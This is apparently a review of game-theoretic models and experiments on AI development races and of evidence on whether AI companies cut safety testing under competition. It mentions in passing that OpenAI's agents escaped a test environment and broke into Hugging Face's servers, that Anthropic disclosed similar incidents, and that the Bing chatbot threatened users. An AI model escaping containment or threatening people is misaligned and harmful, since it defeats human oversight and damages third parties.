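In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled developers who compete only with their neighbours in a network. On a regular grid, little changed. In networks where a few developers have very many connections, unsafe play became much less common in short races. Making the best-connected developers permanently safe reduced it further, and in a long race one such developer in a thousand was usually enough to convert everyone to safe play. The benefit almost vanished when they divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so it depends on the best-connected developers also being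 richer. These results probably have little bearing on a handful of leading AI companies that all compete with one another.

### Who enters the race?

These models take the number of teams as given. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) makes that number depend on the cost of competing. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The paper treats the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses.

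A team with a one-in-ten chance at a prize worth 100 has no reason to spend more than 10, so it stays out if serious research costs 15. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that there will probably never be many of them because AGI is so difficult to build. On this view, a rising cost of research could make the race safer by reducing the number of teams.

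Naudé and Dimitri also found that an intermediate prize, something valuable that a team can win on the way to AGI, would raise the quality of research and make AGI more likely, which would make public control more urgent. In the model of Han and colleagues, income along the way instead gives teams a reason to care about more than finishing first. Revenue from chatbots could have both effects, bringing powerful AI closer while making teams less desperate in each round. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and having governments buy it, to lower the teams' payoff, raise the research needed to compete and encourage cooperation.

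### Safety as a collective action problem

Car makers and drug companies also compete to be first, but they do not usually abandon safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) attribute this to customers, courts and regulators, who make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers, regulators and even developers cannot easily judge whether an AI system is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

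When outside pressure is weak, responsible development becomes a collective action problem, like the one the three cooks faced over their gas pipes. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another to cooperate, they gain a lot if they all do, a company that is careful alone loses little, one that cheats gains little, and everyone suffers if nobody is careful.

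In the race between two careful or hasty teams described earlier, trust becomes useful once the payoffs for care have improved enough, and the more they improve, the less trust the teams need. At a 20% risk of disaster, haste is the better choice whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust helps. At a 30% risk, care is the better choice for a team that is at least 78% sure its rival will be careful too. At 40%, the team needs to be only 50% sure.

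Like Armstrong and colleagues, Askell and colleagues expect close competition at the front to increase the risk, because a small advantage is then worth more. But they are less sure that there is a race to win. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and some research on other industries suggests that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. AI development may also have no finish line. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

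For companies, Askell and colleagues suggest joint research on safety, more openness to oversight, rewards for meeting standards, and correcting false beliefs about how far their interests conflict. They note that one example of self-regulation, the American nuclear industry's inspection body, has a better reputation than another, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose penalties. They do not test their five factors on AI companies.

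### Do people play this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race into a game for pairs of people recruited online. Han also led the work on the 2019 model. Each participant played a company racing for technological supremacy. A safe move advanced the company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

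The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The loser got no prize and faced no risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the winner's risk was that figure times the share of their moves that were unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% risk.

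The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Before collecting any data, they registered two predictions. The first was that people would play safe more often at a 90% risk than at 60%. The second was that a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would be related to unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, the average rate of unsafe play was 55.8% at the 60% risk and 56.4% at the 90% risk, and the gamble a person chose did not predict their unsafe play.

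Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% risk to their original plan after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Members of this group played unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But they took part months after the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. In a regression that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences were no longer significant.

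These rates match the theory poorly. The three risk levels fall into the three zones of the short-race model, so we would expect unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and safe play at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of their own game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed that model and reported its main predictions as 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% unsafe play. To fit the data more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying depend much less on earnings and add more random switching. With that much noise, the model gives little evidence of where a real threshold might lie.

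People also lost many points by rushing. At a 90% risk, two players who always played safe would have averaged 59 points each, and two who never did would have averaged about 7. The prize rule may have encouraged unsafe play, because a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe by half a step. In a nine-round game, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and gives an expected 99 points, but if both players reason this way, neither gets the easy win.

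### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests had failed. Most clearly, people responded to their rivals. In a simple regression, the odds of an unsafe move were a little over twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later, though this link was weaker in the fuller regressions.

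The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for the player's opening move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report a regression of the type they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor being behind (p = 0.064) quite reaches significance as a predictor of risk-taking. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway. The experiment moderately supports the idea that one player's haste provokes the other's, and weakly supports the idea that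 players who are behind take the most risks.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against copies of itself. Five of the seven were small, cheap versions, and stronger models were available by the end of the year. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and 56% for people.

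Pham and colleagues give separate rates at each risk level for five of the models. The table lists the models from least to most unsafe play at the 90% risk level, and the human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
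| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was one of the weakest predictors of what the model did. Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk. It played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at high risk, which is close to what would earn both players the most.

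Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. This is a weak test of the prediction that more teams bring more danger, because adding players also changed the payoffs and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

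The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the company's executive. Unsafe play rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points when the description changed from the most cautious to the most daring. A model's rate of unsafe play in this game therefore partly reflects its instructions, and is a poor guide to how it would behave if a company let it make a real decision.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22.2% of the time.

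### From players to companies

A game can isolate a mechanism that is hard to see in a company's records. The participants were strangers who could not talk to each other and had no history of rivalry. If they really matched each other's unsafe moves, then the prize is enough to start a race to the bottom, even without personal hostility.

Players could match those moves because the screen showed them what the rival had just done, along with its progress and accumulated risk. AI companies can see one another's products but not their safety levels, so they have to respond to rumours, release dates and guesses. That could weaken the copying, or make it worse if companies overestimate how much their rivals are cutting corners.

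Participants also knew the exact odds of a setback and could lose only their own small winnings. An executive does not know the odds and risks other people's safety as well as the company's money. Some people take more care when others could get hurt, but some take less when others will bear the loss. The experiment does not show how executives would respond in a boardroom, where lawyers, investors and safety staff also influence decisions.

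A more basic gap is that everyone in the human experiment had exactly one rival. Nobody developed the technology alone, so the results cannot show that competition made people less careful. They also cannot show whether a third or fifth competitor would make things worse.

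## Which predictions survive when the assumptions are relaxed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a two-team version of the original model, so that the top score no longer always wins, and this weakened the case for keeping capabilities secret. Other researchers have since changed other assumptions, such as the single choice of safety level. In most of their models, extra competitors and hostility make a race more dangerous. The results differ on whether a close race is worse and whether fear of a disaster slows anyone down.

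### When the stronger team can lose

In the version with luck, a team's chance of winning is

1 / [1 + exp(−m × lead)],

where the lead is the team's score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small lead wins it. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and if m is 50, it wins more than 99% of the time. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

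Suppose two equally capable teams know each other's capabilities and both choose a safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is es × mε/4. The cut also costs ε/2, because the team has an even chance of winning with an AI that is now more dangerous by ε. Setting the two equal gives

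s = 2/(me), with a maximum of 1.

At an enmity of 0.9, the teams take full precautions when m is below about 2.2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20. In the original model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness never reduces the risk when capabilities are private or unknown. For public capabilities, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost by chance. In their simulations with public capabilities, the risk climbs steeply as decisiveness (m) increases, then declines slightly once m passes 20.

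Learning a rival's capability can make teams more careful or less. If they discover that they are far apart, the follower has little to gain from haste and the leader can be careful without falling behind. If they discover that they are nearly level, both cut precautions to get ahead. Luck weakens this second effect, because a small cut in precautions no longer guarantees a win in a near tie. Luck helps less when capabilities are private, because the danger then comes mainly from weak teams that win, and luck lets them win more often.

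With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if m is above about 6. That threshold is specific to these values, for which the original model's formulas give almost the same risk, about 49.5%, in both conditions. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own, whatever the decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and when a project is near its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed greatly, and the American government began to spend heavily on speed. By this reasoning, companies scaling up a proven kind of AI model are in a more decisive race than scientists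 still looking for the right approach.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases as illustrations, and some fit their model loosely. In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so they built their own quickly. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a team that takes risks because it privately believes it is behind. It shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but a country can build more missiles without building them less safely.

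Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, the formula for the safety level gives half its previous value. Each team benefits less from its own caution, because part of that caution protects a rival's victory. This version is closer to the present AI industry, where trailing companies also release their models.

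### Is a close race worse?

In the original model with public information, the leader is least careful when its rival is right behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this depends on enmity and on how capable the follower is. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At each step, they choose whether to use it or wait, and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster, but a state that learns enough can eventually use the technology safely.

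If enmity is moderate, or the follower has little chance anyway, the follower waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because the follower becomes willing to use the technology too early. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind, and catching up reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, where runners who are far behind give up, runners who are neck and neck can hope to win honestly, and a runner who is slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

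The experiment found weak evidence that people take more risks when they are behind, which fits the high-enmity case better than the original model. In the AI industry, a company a few months behind the leader could therefore be more reckless than either of two companies tied for first. Throughout the model, enmity either increases the danger or has no effect.

Safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version available carries an 18% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. In the safest equilibrium, the follower considers this too dangerous and waits. If research cuts the risk to 16%, both states use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements lower that chance. Economists call this risk compensation, and it resembles driving faster after fitting better brakes.

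The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some of its discoveries if the follower gives up the race. Its example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. A promise of regular payments would not work as well, because the follower would foresee that the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the follower able to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

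When the rewards for winning are high, this kind of deal is possible only if the gap between the leader and the follower is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is too far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to get an offer. The deal can work even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

### What if resources are limited?

In the original model, each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

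Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety. When there are more firms, the effect reverses. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the original paper's advice to merge teams.

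The fixed pool is the assumption most open to doubt. A new AI company often brings new investors, and existing companies may raise more money in response. The result applies best to resources whose supply is hard to expand quickly, such as advanced chips or experienced researchers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains, a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

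Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the same logic to two players deciding whether to launch AGI first. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Launching costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 200. A player that launches can expect 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. If it lets its rival launch, it can expect −100. Launching is therefore better by 40, although both players would be better off if nobody launched.

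If the disaster is ten times worse, launching gives −960 and waiting gives −1,000, so the advantage of going first is still 40. The harm from the disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make players launch but too small to make launching worthwhile in itself. The larger disaster widens this range from 20–220 to 20–2,020.

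A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, launching first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 units if a disaster would do 200 units of damage, and 200 if it would do 2,000. The players most worried about a disaster can therefore be the most eager to launch.

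The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival immediately launches an AGI that is just as likely to fail. If waiting instead delayed the first launch, both players would gain time for safety research, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a severe enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable, but argues that this model describes the period before a race begins.

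Tan suggests making the player that launches liable for the damage, or sharing the prize. In the example, giving the loser a quarter of the prize would reduce the advantage of going first from 40 to 15. The windfall clause is also based on sharing the prize.

### When companies can respond to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the danger determines whether two companies can keep to a safe pace. Let g be the speed of safety research, as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible only when the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

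If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). They prefer racing together to pacing together when the danger of racing, expressed as a rate of disaster, is below this figure. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, a company ahead of its rival gains by slowing down even if the rival keeps racing.

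In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is a half, which makes the two figures 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, as in the two-team race with a 30% risk of disaster. Both companies would prefer pacing. Faster safety research and more patient companies also make pacing easier to sustain.

Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. If its AI is only moderately ahead of safety research, the leader holds back until its rival catches up, and then both continue at the speed of safety research. If its AI is too far ahead, the leader keeps racing. The companies also count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, so a risk too low to make them pace could still be far too high for everyone else.

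Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan about the size of the danger because they make different assumptions about restraint. In Tan's model, a player that holds back only lets its rival launch instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down keeps the most advanced AI from getting further ahead of safety research, at least until the rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too.

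A company can respond to a rival only if it can see what the rival is doing. Suppose a company's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, six months after building it. With g at a half, a company that secretly broke an agreement to pace could gain a lead worth three months of work at top speed before its rival noticed. At low levels of danger, pacing fails even with a very short delay. At intermediate levels it is possible only if the delay is short enough, and at high levels it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay.

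Secrecy therefore has a cost that the original model leaves out, because it makes a rival that cheats harder to catch.

Companies may also hold back for a selfish reason. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each launch immediately or spend the first of two periods testing. The companies use similar technology, so one company's launch helps show whether the other's AI is safe. Each may therefore wait for its rival to take the risk of launching first.

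When the technology is unlikely to be unsafe, an early launch brings a large market share, and the companies launch too soon. At higher risks, too few companies launch early to maximize their combined profits. At still higher risks, neither launches early, which is also best for their profits. Choi and colleagues also find that premature launches are more likely when the companies' technology is similar. If one company's AI is safe, the other's probably is too, which makes a head start more valuable. In some cases, a company launches early only because it expects its rival to do so.

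These results assume that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe AI. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but less so for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

### How large is the effect?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the difference between a race and a coordinated pace. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all.

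Three racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
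| Three labs, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The figures for the race are therefore assumed, and the model calculates how the other cases differ from the race. If the race is given a 25% risk instead, the common rule gives 3.8%, a much smaller improvement.

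The tiny share under the common rule also depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, however slowly the labs go. At that rate, computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, and 0.06% of the final amount would be more than all the computing power a lab had at the start.

Most of the pressure to race in the baseline comes from the contest for the prize. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the takeoff, by about 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Of that 0.083, the labs' impatience accounts for 0.0025, and 0.005 arises because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest.

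These forces reinforce each other, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the labs already take into account all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. In the case with a 25% risk, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

Gan's result about extra competitors does not require a fixed pool of resources, because each new lab in this model has its own computing power. The result does assume that adding a lab leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged if every lab's research share stays the same. If each lab adds a hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs.

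One lab acting carefully on its own reduces the risk by less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs drops to the coordinated share, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment by one firm makes its rivals slow down, but judging by Gan's figures, the response could be modest.

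In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately and in full. No lab could then get ahead by working faster. Any research would bring advanced AI closer for the whole industry and add to the danger in the same proportion, so labs would weigh the two as they would under a rule binding all of them. Bostrom feared instead that openness could make the race too close for safety.

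That result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A delay gives the lab that made the discovery a head start, and private research restarts the race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. Companies commonly release a finished model while keeping the next one secret, which falls far short of full publication and could still produce the close race that Bostrom described.

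### Four predictions to check

The later models provide the least information about µ, the importance of capability. µ is easily confused with decisiveness, but the two have opposite effects on how much safety choices influence who wins. When µ is high, precautions rarely change the winner, whereas in a highly decisive race even a tiny cut in safety can determine the winner if the competitors are close.

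As Bova and colleagues point out, a high µ also means that safety precautions slow a lab relatively little, but risk compensation can undo some of this benefit. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement in several cases. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, risk compensation can cancel the whole improvement.

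| Change, other things equal | Original result | What later models change | What one would observe if the prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teams | More danger, with exceptions when teams know only their own capability | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Gan also find more danger. Individual labs may slow down if each adds its own hazard. | After a serious new competitor appears, companies shorten testing or spend a smaller share on safety, and give the competition as a reason. |
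| More information about capabilities | More danger than under ignorance; public information may be better or worse than private | Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck favours public information. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder. | Companies cut precautions after learning that a rival is close, and keep them after learning that it is far away. |
| More enmity | More danger | The result survives. Stafford and colleagues add that high enmity can make a capable follower more dangerous than a level rival. | Companies take more risks against the rivals whose success they mind most. |
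| Greater importance of capability | Less danger | Stafford and colleagues and Gan find that competitors may respond to safer technology by taking more risks. | Companies keep precautions that barely affect their position, and cut them when a few weeks of testing could cost them the lead. |

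## Did AI companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals?

The original model's central prediction is that AI companies take fewer precautions than they would without rivals. Nobody can test this directly, because no frontier developer has been without rivals since 2022. The indirect evidence covers testing times, staff and computing power for safety, published safety reports and written promises. A decline in any of these is stronger evidence for the model if people inside the company attribute it to competition.

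### How long do companies test their models?

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March, after six months of testing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today", meaning the race with Google.

Within days the chatbot had produced threats against some users and a declaration of love for a New York Times reporter, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. The company said it had not expected such long conversations and could find such problems only by letting the public use the product. In 2024 it confirmed to the New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without prior approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. This fits the prediction fairly well, since Microsoft skipped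 a check while openly trying to overtake Google. The board might not have caught the problem, though, and the remedy took only a few days.

OpenAI's testing was much shorter by May 2024, when it spent one week checking GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the tests described them to the Washington Post. Some safety staff felt pressed to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule was squeezed but thought a week had been enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand, and if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

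The Post's sources blamed the launch date and did not mention a rival. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to 13 May to get ahead of a Google event the next day. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, GPT-4o is close to a textbook case of a company cutting safety work to keep up with a rival.

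In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3. In this case people involved did name competitors. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, by their account, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and testers lacked the time and resources to be thorough. OpenAI had run its most demanding tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, which require retraining the model, only on older and weaker models. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought the company should have been getting more cautious. Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had saved time.

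Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a big step beyond its predecessor, while o3 was one of several releases in quick succession. Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much testing gets done. Ten testers working for six months put in about 260 weeks of work, and a hundred working for two weeks put in 200, not counting any automated tests.

New training methods, as well as pressure from rivals, may explain the faster schedule. OpenAI explains in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that these methods let it produce better models more often. It therefore runs automated tests on every important release and occasionally uses slower investigations by human experts to check that the automated tests work. A company without rivals might have done the same, but it would have had less reason to rush each release.

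### Have companies held models back?

OpenAI has also delayed releases. In July 2025, Altman postponed the company's downloadable model for more safety tests, days before its planned launch. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* describes the delay as indefinite, but OpenAI released the model in early August. Extra care made sense here because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

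The delay of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI paused part of the work on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level, and the company released it with stronger protections two days later.

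Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about its cyber capabilities. The delay lasted 27 days from announcement to release, a real sacrifice in a market where four companies released models within 72 hours of one another that September.

The timing was also unusual. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but politicians and state law officers were already demanding answers, so a careless launch could have hurt OpenAI even without causing a catastrophe. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the August pause as a possible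 guide for the future. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), she said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, were moving too fast to do things well.

### Staff and computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. Giving a figure was unusual, because companies rarely reveal how they divide their computing power.

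The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 around the launch of GPT-4o, and OpenAI moved the remaining work to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, people familiar with the team told Fortune it had never received close to the promised fifth of computing power.

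In a letter that summer, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Altman answered that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety across the whole company. This promise is looser, because safety in that broad sense can include work that a company needs anyway to sell a chatbot, such as preventing offensive answers.

Even if OpenAI had kept its original pledge, safety research could have received a shrinking share of the company's computing power. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the total four years later, even if OpenAI never cut the team's computing power.

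Shortages like the one Leike described may come from competition, since a company fighting for customers needs its computers for products. They may also come from ordinary demand, because ChatGPT's users would have kept those computers busy even if Google had no chatbot. The departures are even harder to interpret. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar research, so some of the safety work OpenAI lost moved to a rival. Axios noted that by August 2026 Heidecke and several other people in senior safety or ethics roles had also left OpenAI, but their departures don't show how many people still worked on safety there.

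OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in the autumn of 2026: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

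Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter describes him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

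OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even in the researchers' account, safety conflicted with the company's interests in general, and no particular rival was involved. The researchers also worry in their letter that colleagues will now be slower to object. The models do not cover this effect because they treat each company as a single decision-maker.

### Late reports and longer ones

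Frontier developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release an important model, but several reports came late. OpenAI published its report for GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short first report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its report in late August.

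Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, had labelled it experimental and would publish a report later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If both companies did the tests, the delays in reporting kept information from the public but did not make the models less safe. Skipping a report lets a company launch sooner, as one would expect in a race, but there is little direct evidence that rivals were the reason for the delays.

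Reports have also become much longer. The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, was 60 pages long, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was about 120. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so publishing one on time is no longer good evidence that a developer is taking care voluntarily.

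Most recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Their job, as described in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

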